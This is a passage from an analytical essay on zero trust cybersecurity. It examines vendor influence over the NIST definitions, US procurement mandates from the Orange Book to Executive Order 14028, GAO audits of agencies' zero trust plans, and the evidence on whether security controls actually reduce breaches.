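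The guide also shows a sales category entering the official vocabulary. It adds secure access service edge (SASE) to the three approaches in the 2020 document. Gartner introduced the term in 2019 for a bundle of network and security services, usually delivered from the cloud. In NIST's description, the bundle includes a web filter, a firewall and zero trust network access (ZTNA). Five of the 19 systems used SASE, four of them in combination with another approach. Zero trust had been a doctrine about access, but it now appeared both as an architecture that SASE could implement and as one component of the SASE bundle.

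The laboratory kept a firewall around the whole environment and another for each simulated company inside it. This is compatible with zero trust, since the Jericho Forum had also allowed boundary firewalls to stay, but it shows that slogans about abolishing the perimeter were never a good guide to what engineers would build.

### Can buyers tell the difference?

Vendors have less power over a term's meaning if buyers can judge what they are getting. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) suggests that many cannot. Joseph Hubback, the consultant who wrote it, held confidential, open-ended interviews with more than 100 people between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers, and the rest included vendors, business leaders, regulators and people who assess products.

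Ninety per cent of the interviewees thought that security technology was less effective than it needed to be. When Hubback asked how organisations evaluate a product's effectiveness, nobody referred to a common definition, and many said they had not considered the question before. One security officer said, "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". Hubback concluded that the main cause was economic, with security being another of Akerlof's markets for lemons, and sellers gaining more from marketing and from reaching the market early than from making the product work better. About two-thirds of the interviewees proposed independent, transparent assessment as the remedy.

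The study is good evidence of what experienced people in the industry believed, but weaker evidence of how well products worked. Hubback did not test any products, and the interviewees were not a random sample. Those who saw a problem all accepted the economic explanation, but Hubback had presented it to them first, so they might not have reached it on their own. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, and a vendor that believes its product is better than its rivals' would benefit if buyers could tell the difference. The study also covers security technology in general, so it cannot show that zero trust buyers were worse informed than others.

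Rose and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about zero trust itself a few months earlier. They invited vendors to present their products and found that the industry had no common terms, which made it hard for agencies to write purchasing requirements. Buyers also had no standard for judging whether products would work together. No vendor offered a complete solution, and Rose and colleagues judged the technology not yet mature enough for widespread adoption. They wrote the tenets and the descriptions of the approaches partly to give buyers a neutral vocabulary.

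These conditions make capture easier, because a buyer who cannot judge a product has to rely on something else, such as a ranking, a familiar phrase or the seller's work with NIST. NIST states that it "does not certify, validate, or endorse products or services", but a company can truthfully advertise that it took part in the project, and a hurried buyer may take this as NIST's approval.

### How much influence did vendors have?

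People with something to sell helped write or shape official advice on zero trust. Forrester promoted its model to NIST in writing, and vendors presented their views while NIST was drafting. Tetrate, which sells software for controlling traffic between applications, reports that its founding engineer Zack Butcher co-wrote a companion to the 2020 document, on enforcing policies for individual applications across several clouds. Most of the people named on the 2025 guide are vendor staff, and SASE became one of its approaches.

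The broader complaint, that zero trust is mainly a way to sell things, is harder to establish. ACM Queue reports that some people regard it as "a marketing tool to sell existing best practice". This could be true of many advertisements without being true of the official texts. To show that vendors had captured the definition, a critic would need an example of a tenet that changed at a vendor's request and to that vendor's benefit. The critic could look for one in the public drafts and any comments on them. Vendors' participation alone is not enough evidence, because most people who know how to build a gateway work for companies that sell them.

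Some of the text runs against the vendors' interests. Rose and colleagues criticise vendors' reliance on proprietary connections between products, warn buyers about becoming dependent on one supplier, and call for open standards. They also wrote the tenets without reference to any particular technology. The 2025 guide lists what the partners' products could not do together and names many of them. Vendors with full control over the guide would be unlikely to include such a list.

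The clauses that loosen the doctrine most also seem to suit adopters at least as well as sellers. An agency with a 30-year-old payroll database needs the enclave model, and an agency with a small budget needs permission to take its time. Agencies had taken part in the work since the 2018 workshop, and the federal chief information officers oversaw the document. A vendor might have preferred a strict deadline for replacing everything. It is therefore more plausible that the organisations that would have to comply, rather than vendors, softened the requirement, much as American employers did with civil rights law, though openly and for practical reasons.

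Defenders of the vendors can add that few organisations could have built their own tools as Google did, and that the 19 systems, despite their gaps, ran on products anyone could buy. NIST's text has also remained free to read and is not under copyright in the United States. However, NIST received notice of at least one patent claim that might affect organisations following the 2020 document. It obtained an assurance that the holder either had no essential patent or would license it on reasonable terms. Nobody had identified such a claim on the 2025 guide by the time it was published.

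NIST's published definition of zero trust limits what vendors can claim only if buyers use it. NIST owns neither the phrase nor any test for it, so a vendor can label a login page "zero trust" while the official definition stays the same. A buyer who has read NIST's seven tenets can ask which ones the product covers and which the organisation must carry out itself. The buyer can then ask the vendor to test whether a computer in the marketing department can reach the payroll server.

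## Did government mandates change practice or paperwork?

A government can order its own agencies to adopt a practice, or refuse to buy from companies that don't follow it. The United States used both kinds of rule, called procurement mandates, to improve computer security in the 1980s and has used them for zero trust since 2021. Both times, agencies mostly did what they could easily buy or write down. Changes to how their systems worked came more slowly, and nobody has measured some of them.

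### C2 by 1992

The first attempt grew out of a military problem. By 1970 the Air Force's transport command wanted to plan its occasional secret missions on the same mainframe that staff without security clearances would use for ordinary cargo. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department spent much of that decade paying researchers to build operating systems that could keep such users apart. In the late 1970s the department decided instead to write down what a secure system needed and have computer companies submit their commercial products for evaluation.

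The NSA's computer security centre published the Orange Book in August 1983. At grade C2, users decide who may open their files, and the system records what they do. From B1 upwards, the system itself labels information by its classification and stops programs from copying a top-secret file to where someone with a lower clearance could read it. Grades B2, B3 and A1 require increasingly rigorous evidence that the design is sound. The NSA's staff expected companies to pass C2 quickly, treat B1 as "training wheels", and do the important work at the upper grades.

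By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above, and three products had passed at B1. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, attributes the shortage at the higher ratings largely to a lack of buyers. Digital Equipment cancelled its evaluation of a high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. The strict controls were also hard to work with, and when the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on military email, the system was almost unusable.

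The government had already lowered its target by 1987, when a federal committee ordered agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations then increased. By Lipner's figures, there were 10 at all grades from 1984 to 1987, 20 from 1988 to 1992, and 46 from 1993 to 1998. They peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Some were repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

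Agencies had little to do. Most large vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so an agency that bought an ordinary system usually complied by default. The vendors had to do the work, and some products fell short. IBM expected its mainframe security product, RACF, to get C2, but it got only C1 in 1984. According to discussions at the time, RACF did not ensure that a new file was free of data left over from deleted ones, a control that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. A competing product had the control and passed.

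Evaluation also produced a lot of paperwork. The Orange Book required little documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents because they could not otherwise understand the products. Companies hired staff or contractors to write documents for the evaluators that their own programmers did not use. This is close to what Power later called colonisation. Companies also complained that the rules changed during the process. A 1988 entry in an online forum shared by evaluators and companies defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant".

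The scheme ended in the late 1990s. It had been open only to American companies, so other countries set up their own, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. The Common Criteria replaced the American and European schemes in 1999. By then computing had also moved on from the machines the Orange Book described. Schaefer, who contributed to the book, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its grades applied explicitly to standalone computers. In the same years, people who looked for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others.

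Lipner judges the Orange Book a failure if it was meant to produce many highly secure systems. The case for success is stronger if it was meant to make companies include basic controls, since the features required for its C2 rating are common today. This somewhat supports the view that a modest requirement can raise the minimum. But Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added those features anyway, and whether the NSA's particular interpretations were worthwhile.

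### The 2021 order and the 2022 strategy

The zero trust mandate followed a breach. In February 2020 an intruder began hiding code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many agencies used to monitor their networks. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, partly in response.

Much of the order is addressed to the bodies that supervise other agencies. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, draws 55 leadership and oversight requirements from the order's 115 provisions. Most are the responsibility of CISA, NIST and OMB. By March 2024 the responsible bodies had completed 49 of the 55, including all eight in the section on modernising federal security, which contains the zero trust provisions.

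That completion rate is high, but the tasks consisted of directing or assisting other agencies. OMB could complete one by issuing a memorandum, regardless of what agencies then did with it. GAO also asked the chief information security officers of six agencies what made their work difficult, and they cited, among other things, a focus on compliance at the expense of resilience. GAO compared this concern with the order's text and concluded that the order addressed it.

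OMB's 2022 strategy (M-22-09) turned the order into instructions for each agency. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the Secret Service, lists 15 actions that the strategy requires, most of them by the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies also had to send OMB a plan. Some of these requirements have an obvious test, while others mainly require agencies to write a document. The table gives examples, with a suggested check for each.

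| Requirement | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Login for staff that resists phishing | Send staff to a fake login page and see whether the details they enter open an account |
| At least one fact about the device in each access decision | Use a valid login on an unknown computer |
| Encryption of all web traffic, including inside the agency | Request internal pages without encryption |
| At least one internal application that works over the public internet | Open it from outside, without a VPN |
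| A reliable inventory of devices | Compare it with a scan of the network |
| "Work toward" servers that staff replace instead of modifying | No result would clearly count as failure |
| A plan for adopting zero trust | Read it |

Even the testable requirements can be narrow. An agency with hundreds of internal applications meets the fourth requirement by opening up one of them. It meets the second if its system checks whether a laptop is up to date, even if the system then admits an outdated one.

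None of the 15 actions requires an agency to divide its network so that a marketing employee's computer cannot connect to the payroll server. The strategy instead asked agencies to describe their approach to isolation in the plans they sent to OMB. Dividing the network would do the most to stop lateral movement, but under the mandate an agency could begin that change with a written description.

The main deadline passed on 30 September 2024, but agencies are still accountable for following the guidance, and GAO assessed them against it in August 2026. Civilian agencies must also follow a December 2024 CISA directive on cloud service settings. The Defense Department has its own deadline at the end of fiscal 2027. The attestation form for software suppliers, a major part of the 2021 programme, is no longer a government-wide requirement.

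### Twenty plans, five with full marks

The most complete account of civilian agencies is GAO's *Cybersecurity: Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust Architecture* (18 November 2026), which covers 22 large ones. Almost all of them had plans for zero trust, but as of August 2026 only five had addressed all the OMB and NIST guidance that GAO selected for the review.

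Bracken (2026) reports in the FedScoop article *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* that twenty agencies had fully developed plans and NASA had partly met the requirements for one. The Department of Health and Human Services had chosen not to write a central plan and instead tracked its many component agencies on CISA's maturity model. Five agencies met all the guidance: the Departments of Transportation, Veterans Affairs and Labor, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration.

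Under one item of guidance, agencies are to record the current zero trust maturity of all their most valuable assets and every system whose failure would have a high impact. Thirteen agencies had done this fully, six partly, and three not at all. The request is modest, because an agency can record a low level of maturity and still comply. GAO argued for the requirement on the grounds that an agency without this record may not know which of its critical systems still rely on the old perimeter, and its leaders cannot easily decide where to spend money first.

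Agency officials gave many reasons for the gaps, including limited staffing and funding. GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies that had fallen short. Thirteen agreed, while the Small Business Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior neither agreed nor disagreed.

GAO assessed what the agencies' plans contained. It did not report how many requests their systems check, or whether agencies with better plans had fewer breaches. GAO warns that the other 17 agencies are at increased risk of cyberattack, but it infers this from what good planning should achieve. The auditors also noted that agencies were still implementing zero trust despite the gaps in their plans.

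Within five days, the distinction between planning and adoption was lost in a press headline, without any vendor or agency having to exaggerate. Bracken's article ran under the headline that five agencies had "fully adopted" zero trust measures, though it opened by contrasting plentiful plans with poor implementation. GAO's summary made the confusion easy, because it described the five as having addressed "all federal guidance on zero trust implementation and IT planning", which a hurried reader could take as a description of their networks.

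An agency with an incomplete plan may have done a lot of engineering that it has not documented, and one with a complete plan may have serious weaknesses. Veterans Affairs was among the five, but another GAO audit found that, as of July 2025, the department had left two high-risk flaws unrepaired for 17 to 21 months, although its policy allows 60 days. An intruder can use an unrepaired flaw whatever the plan contains. However, a zero trust plan does not commit an agency to fixing every flaw on time, and the department may have repaired these two before August 2026.

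Audits of individual systems usually produce less favorable results. In June 2026, GAO reported on three key security practices in eight cloud systems at four agencies, including Transportation and Veterans Affairs. The agencies had fully carried out all three practices for three of the systems and partly for the other five. Eight systems are too few to judge whole departments, but GAO did examine what staff were doing.

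### The Secret Service's plan and its email servers

The review of the Secret Service is more useful than a survey because the auditors examined both its documents and its machines. In February 2022 the agency had rated itself on 31 functions in the first draft of CISA's maturity model. It rated itself Advanced on 24, Optimal on one and Traditional on six.

Six months later GAO found that the agency had not reached even the basic level of OMB's separate scale for logging, a level that requires records of only the most critical events. Officials blamed administrative problems with a contract for a new tool. The agency had also not started moving its equipment to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. OMB had required agencies to support IPv6 on their public servers by the end of fiscal 2012. Ten years later the Secret Service's public email servers and eight other public-facing systems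 still did not support it.

The agency graded itself Advanced on most functions but lacked the records it would need to notice an intruder and work out what had happened, and the grades alone did not show this. The logging and IPv6 findings do not prove that the self-assessment was false, because CISA's model covers much more than logging, and IPv6 is an addressing system with some security benefits, not a principle of zero trust.

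GAO made two recommendations, one about paperwork and one about practice. The agency's plan dated from before OMB's strategy and covered only six of the strategy's 15 actions, so GAO asked for a fuller one. It also asked the agency to complete the overdue move to IPv6, especially on its public systems. GAO confirmed in January 2023, two months after its report came out, that the new plan was finished. In January 2026 the IPv6 recommendation was still open because the agency had not supplied enough evidence to close it. Changing equipment naturally takes longer than rewriting a plan, but three years is a long time for email servers whose original deadline was in 2012.

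The IPv6 case suggests that public checking is not enough to make agencies comply. Anyone can look up whether an email server has an IPv6 address, just as anyone could test a federal website for HTTPS. But senders using IPv6 could fall back on IPv4, so their mail still arrived. Missing the deadline caused no obvious trouble for the Secret Service or the people who emailed it.

### Tools and settings across the government

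CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which dates from 2012, gives agencies tools for monitoring their own networks. OMB's strategy relies on it for device inventories. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed 23 civilian agencies about the programme. Twenty-two said it had helped reduce insecure settings and known flaws, and GAO judged that it had generally met expectations for supporting zero trust.

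Progress was weakest in network security and data protection, which matter a great deal to zero trust. Officials from 21 of the 23 agencies said they had not yet fully put in place the programme's tools for these areas, and several blamed a lack of guidance. Four agencies said the programme helped to automate their security reports, but seven said data errors were forcing staff to make corrections by hand. All four of GAO's recommendations were still open in May 2026.

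The agencies reported this evidence themselves, and they have little reason to tell auditors that a free tool is useless. Their admissions of incomplete work are more credible because they make the agencies look bad.

CISA's cloud directive relied less on agencies' own reports. It required specific settings for cloud services by June 2025, and CISA supplied tools for assessing them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 civilian agencies missed the deadline for at least some of the settings, and 78 still had not finished in February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

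Some of the missing settings were basic, such as blocking outdated login methods and requiring a second proof of identity. The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved", although ten more agencies complied in February than at the deadline. The measure also counted an agency as failing whether it lacked one required setting or all of them, so it cannot show how much practice changed in the 78 agencies. Many of them may have adopted most of the settings.

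The inspector general's explanation was that CISA has no power to make agencies follow its directives, even though they are officially called "binding operational directives". Starks adds that CISA did not respond to the report. The cloud settings were at least as easy to test as HTTPS, but the public cannot see them by visiting a website. An agency that left a setting unchanged was unlikely to be penalized or named in a newspaper article, at least until the inspector general checked.

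### Checking the Defense Department's list

The Defense Department's 91 target activities are more precise than anything OMB asked of civilian agencies, so it matters whether anyone verifies them. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 of the department's business programmes and found that four had no plan for adopting zero trust by the 2027 deadline. That finding again concerns plans, and it doesn't show how much of the work the other 20 programmes had done.

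The department has also tested security more directly. Officials have described having teams attack the Navy's Flank Speed cloud service while its defenders worked alongside them. Such a test can show whether a completed activity stops attackers, so it provides much stronger evidence than a component marking the activity complete on a spreadsheet. But Flank Speed is one well-funded service that the Navy built on a modern cloud platform, and it cannot represent the whole department.

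*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 3 December 2026) reported on a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Experts in the article called zero trust a moving target rather than an end state. This repeats the journey metaphor, and experts could say the same after any breach, however much of the list the Air Force had completed.

### A signature from the software company

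SolarWinds' customers had installed the hidden code themselves, as a routine update from a supplier they trusted. The 2021 order therefore set requirements for suppliers as well as agencies. According to GAO, by March 2024 the responsible bodies had completed 16 of the order's 17 leadership requirements on the security of the software supply chain. The most visible product of this work was an attestation, an organisation's own signed statement that it meets a requirement.

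In September 2022 OMB told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to following NIST's guidance on secure development. CISA and OMB released a common form in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it and affirmed, in short, that the company:

- develops its software in secure environments, with measures such as separate systems, strong login, encryption and logging;
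- makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy;
- keeps records of where its own code and outside components come from;
- uses automated tools or similar methods to look for flaws, and has a process for handling the flaws that it or others discover.

The form did not ask for test results or other evidence. A company could choose to submit an assessment by an approved outside body instead. Here too, a plan could temporarily take the place of the practice. A company that could not affirm everything could describe what was missing and give a plan for fixing it, and the agency could ask OMB for more time.

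In January 2025, President Biden tried to add checks with an order that would have required companies to send evidence with their attestations and CISA to verify a sample. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the attestation requirement itself and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs from suppliers. Agencies may still use the form.

OMB justified the withdrawal by saying that the process was burdensome and unproven, and that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Critics can add that signing is about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one, in which case buyers would learn nothing from the signature. With a single form, the government also treats a maker of scheduling software much like a maker of network monitors, although a flaw in a network monitor can expose a whole agency.

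Supporters reply that signing carried legal risk, since a knowingly false statement to the government is a crime and a company that lies to win a contract may have to pay damages. An executive who has to sign will probably ask the engineers whether the statements are true, and the engineers may get money to fix any problems they report. A common form also saves companies from answering a different questionnaire for every agency, which they may have to do again now that each agency sets its own terms.

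Both sides had little evidence. The requirement applied to most software for less than two years, and nobody appears to have compared the products of companies that signed with other companies' products or with their own earlier ones. OMB was right that the form was unproven, but it withdrew the form after the government had abandoned the checks that might have produced some proof.

### Which requirements moved practice?

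Requirements changed practice most clearly when an outsider judged whether the adopter had met them and failure had consequences. A company whose operating system did not pass C2 risked losing government customers, so IBM and its competitors had a reason to change their products. Federal agencies that missed the HTTPS deadline appeared on a public list. In both cases, organisations could also make the change without rebuilding their other systems, which may have mattered as much as the outside check.

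The cloud settings and IPv6 requirements are evidence that a clear test is not enough to make agencies comply. Both requirements were specific and could be tested by machine, but an agency could ignore them for years without much consequence. This fits the experiment in Gujarat, where honest measurements went to a regulator with the power to punish. Lack of money is also a less complete explanation than agency officials suggest. Staffing and funding were surely short, but an agency that must choose among its obligations will tend to postpone those that nobody enforces.

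When the government required plans, 20 of 22 agencies wrote full ones, and the Secret Service revised its plan within months. This fits the view that labels displace practice, but the plans are not evidence that the agencies were pretending. An agency has to decide what to protect before it can protect it, and the 13 agencies that had recorded the maturity of all their critical systems had useful information. GAO could find out whether the plans led to the planned work by returning to the same agencies and examining their systems.

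The public record contains almost no evidence on whether agencies met the central demand of zero trust. No federal audit described here counted the share of internal requests that pass through a policy check, or tried to find out how many systems an ordinary employee's computer can reach. The order covered all civilian agencies at once, so there is no comparison group, and many agencies would have bought better login systems and moved to the cloud without it. The mandate may have sped up those purchases considerably or just given a new name to spending that was already planned.

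## Did adopters become more secure?

Zero trust is meant to make breaches rarer or less damaging. Testing whether it does requires data on breaches, losses or other harms. Researchers have such data on several of the controls that make up zero trust and on a few security certificates, but very little on zero trust as a whole.

Breaches are hard to study under any security doctrine. Organisations often miss intrusions and may not disclose the ones they find. An organisation with good logs finds more intrusions than a careless one, which can make it look less secure. Adopters may also have been richer, larger or more worried than other organisations to begin with. The table ranks types of evidence by how well they deal with these problems, strongest first.

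| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Organisations adopt in random order, and researchers measure harm in all of them | How much adoption changes harm |
| A rule forces some organisations to adopt and leaves similar ones free | The same, if both groups would otherwise have changed alike |
| Adopters compared with non-adopters of similar size, industry and past record | A link that adoption may explain |
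| Adopters compared with everyone else | That adopters differ, for whatever reason |
| Experts judge which past losses the practice would have prevented | An upper limit on the benefit |
| Adopters estimate how much safer they are | What adopters believe |

The Gujarat pollution trial belongs in the top row. Most of the evidence on zero trust belongs in the bottom two.

### Estimates for zero trust itself

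In 2025 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan estimated that zero trust could have prevented up to 31 per cent of cyber losses. Zscaler, which sells zero trust services, funded the work. The analysts used past claims to judge how much of the loss was avoidable, and did not compare companies with and without zero trust. The estimate is therefore an upper limit, which assumes that every victim had a complete, working system and that every attacker who found a route blocked gave up. The figure is still modest for research funded by a seller, since more than two-thirds of losses would have occurred anyway.

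Few organisations have a complete system. In a 2024 Gartner survey, organisations typically reported that their zero trust strategy covered half or less of their systems and reduced their overall risk by a quarter or less. If losses fell evenly across an organisation's systems, covering half of them would lower Marsh McLennan's limit to about 15 per cent. However, Gartner's respondents were judging their own organisations' programmes and had no obvious way to measure the risk that remained.

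Surveys also depend on what respondents mean by zero trust. Aiello's dissertation, *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2024), cites a survey by the technology company Unisys in which 43 per cent of professionals said their companies already had zero trust solutions and another 46 per cent said they were moving towards them. Aiello argues that organisations lack a generally accepted set of controls or measures for judging such a system. If researchers compared breaches between those who answered yes and those who answered no, they could therefore miss a real benefit among the few thorough adopters, whose results would be averaged with those of everyone else who answered yes.

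Menard, Reyes and Bateman (2025), in *Understanding Zero Trust Security Implementations via the MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND Frameworks*, tried to avoid relying on respondents by starting from breaches. They reasoned that if organisations had widely adopted a zero trust principle, the attack techniques it blocks should appear less often in successful breaches. Their method had four steps:

1. They took 9,477 incidents from a public database that the telecommunications company Verizon maintains, most of them from 2014 onwards.
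2. They translated the description of each incident into techniques from a catalogue of attacks published by MITRE, a research organisation.
3. They used a second MITRE catalogue to find the countermeasures that work against each technique, and a report from the vendor F5 to link types of countermeasure to zero trust principles.
4. They tested whether techniques with a given type of countermeasure appeared more or less often than others.

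The results were mixed. Among 92 moderately common attack techniques, those that defenders can counter by isolating parts of a system appeared about 16 per cent less often than comparable ones. Those that defenders can counter by hardening, which means configuring systems to be harder to exploit, appeared about 26 per cent less often. Neither difference was statistically significant among 200 rarer techniques. In both groups, countermeasures that detect intruders made no significant difference, and techniques that defenders can counter with decoys were more common.

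Menard and colleagues conclude that organisations seem to be doing a reasonable job of granting least privilege and verifying requests. Their data cannot support this, because the dataset does not identify which organisations adopted zero trust and includes none that escaped a breach. A technique may also be rare because it is difficult, or because attackers have an easier one. Their interpretation also changes with the result. They treat rare techniques as a sign that organisations have adopted the countermeasure, but suggest that the decoy result, which points the other way, may be a sign that decoys are successfully attracting attackers. The analysis also leaves out the 62 most common techniques, each appearing more than 7,100 times.

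### Evidence on the parts

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which controls work, and much of the best evidence on individual controls comes from insurance claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Each study linked the controls of real organisations to some harm, such as an insurance claim, a ransomware infection or a compromised machine. Because the studies used different measures, the review mainly compared their rankings of controls and looked for controls that repeatedly came near the top.

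The most effective measure was reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Organisations do this by closing unneeded network ports, removing risky services and simplifying their systems. Applying security patches quickly came second. The insurer Coalition, for instance, found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

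The insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls by matching its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. The table gives the six scores that Woods and Seymour report. A higher score means a larger reduction in claims among companies with the control. The right-hand column adds the closest zero trust idea to each control.

| Control | Score | Closest idea in zero trust |
|---|---|---|
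| Hardening | 5.58 | Limiting what each machine exposes to others |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 | Least privilege |
| Monitoring laptops and other devices | 2.23 | Checking the state of the device |
| Security training | 1.76 | None |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | None |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | Establishing who is asking |

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, came last of the eleven, even though studies of individual accounts found it very effective. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. Google found that proof from the user's own device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks.

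Both sets of results can be correct, because protecting an account is different from protecting an organisation. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year. It can expect ten thefts a year. The company then requires a second proof of identity on 950 accounts, which cuts their risk by 99 per cent, but exempts 50 old or shared ones. It can now expect about 0.6 thefts a year, more than four-fifths of them from the exempt accounts. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is still about 45 per cent. Attackers who look for exempt accounts would raise that figure, and others could get in without an account by exploiting an unpatched server.

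Woods and Seymour likewise suggest that companies lose some of the benefit by rolling out the second check inconsistently. They add that Marsh's clients may be large companies whose attackers have the resources to get around it. Marsh also tested each control separately, without accounting for a company's other controls, so its exact ranking may be unreliable.

Another result in the review shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a control from the type of company that uses it. Among ransomware victims, 69 per cent of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the likely explanation is that companies using it were better run in general and therefore better able to recover. If so, good management probably also accounts for some of the reduction in claims that studies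 attribute to a control.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. For example, ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than those without. But of the victims that were able to recover, 65 per cent paid, compared with 84 per cent of the rest. An auditor who asks only whether backups exist would miss this difference.

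Woods and Seymour infer that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and that governments should instead help organisations run their security well, for example through CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which helps staff decide what to repair first. Their criticism of required controls applies to much of the federal zero trust strategy, which requires agencies to have particular controls. But a government can also write rules about how an organisation runs a control. Several of the studies measured patching speed by scanning organisations from outside, and a regulator could do the same. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against yes-or-no checks than against mandates in general. They also warn against simple deadlines for every flaw, since attackers exploit only about 5 per cent of known flaws and staff would waste time on the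 rest.

The review supports zero trust only indirectly. It suggests that some zero trust components are worth having and that a new login page alone may achieve little. Two of the studies found more claims or ransomware among organisations using products from particular VPN suppliers, but this does not show that VPNs in general are dangerous or that a zero trust gateway would be safer. Most of the data also come from external scans, which can detect an outdated web server but not whether a marketing employee's computer can connect to the payroll server. The evidence is therefore weakest on isolation inside the network, which is what most clearly separates zero trust from ordinary good practice.

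Companies with something to sell produced much of this evidence, including Microsoft's 99 per cent figure for its own accounts. However, the controls that ranked highest were mostly routine work by a company's own staff, which is hard to sell. Woods and Seymour say this makes them more confident in the ranking.

### Security tools in American hospitals

If how an organisation runs its controls matters so much, organisations that adopt security mainly for appearance should suffer more breaches than those that build it into daily work. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tested this on more than 5,000 US hospitals, with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. For each year, they counted each hospital's security technologies, up to ten, and recorded whether the hospital reported a breach.

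Across all the hospitals, those with more security technology were more likely to report a breach. Angst and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that publicity about new defences attracts hackers, or that buying them signals that a hospital has valuable data. Hospitals with more tools may also detect more of the intrusions that occur. To check whether breaches had prompted the purchases, the researchers compared technology in one year with breaches in another, and the results barely changed.

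Angst and colleagues then used a growth mixture model, a statistical method for finding groups that follow different paths over time when group membership isn't recorded. They chose a model with two groups. In the first, the likelihood of a breach rose steeply, and it rose faster in hospitals with more security technology. In the second, it rose between 2005 and 2006 and then stayed roughly level. For hospitals with an average amount of security technology, the gap between the two groups' predicted probabilities of a breach grew from 0.3 percentage points in 2005 to 37.8 points in 2013. They call hospitals in the first group symbolic adopters and those in the second substantive adopters.

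Nobody observed how the hospitals used their technology. The model sorted them by their breaches, so "symbolic" hospitals had more breaches almost by construction. Angst and colleagues therefore looked for other support for the labels in the hospitals' characteristics. Drawing on theories like those of Meyer and Rowan, they had predicted that seven traits would make symbolic adoption more likely, and six of the predictions held. Hospitals in the group with rising breaches tended to be older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based, to belong to smaller hospital chains and to be slower to take up new technology. Teaching hospitals, which they had also expected to be symbolic, were more often in the other group.

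These traits could equally well point to a lack of resources. An old, small hospital probably has outdated systems and few security staff, and both would lead to more breaches even if everyone there took security seriously. Angst and colleagues themselves mention old systems and scarce resources as reasons for symbolic adoption. We cannot tell from the data whether a hospital adopted security measures only for appearances or lacked the means to carry them out.

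Angst and colleagues had predicted that more security technology would gradually reduce breaches among substantive adopters, but it did not. At best, substantive adoption kept the risk steady while it grew elsewhere. The study is suggestive evidence that buying tools is not enough, but weak evidence that decoupling was the reason.

### The 92 per cent figure for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for a much narrower set of measures. It grew out of an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. Anne W (2024), in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, writes that the attackers were capable but their techniques were not cutting-edge. The author is head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject. Investigators found that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped each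 attack from progressing:

- firewalls;
- secure configuration of computers and network devices;
- control over who has access to what;
- protection against malicious software;
- prompt security updates.

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and soon required it for some central government contracts. An organisation earns the basic certificate by answering a questionnaire, which a board member signs and an assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

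In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (2024), the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security and that "we can now prove that it does". Clark's main evidence was that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. *The reality of cyber risk*, published by IASME, which runs the scheme, also presents the figure as proof that the controls work.

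The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the policy pays up to £25,000 and is for British organisations with a turnover of less than £20 million that have certified their whole organisation. Anne W's article does not give the number of policies or claims, the period they cover, or any details of the uncertified organisations in the comparison.

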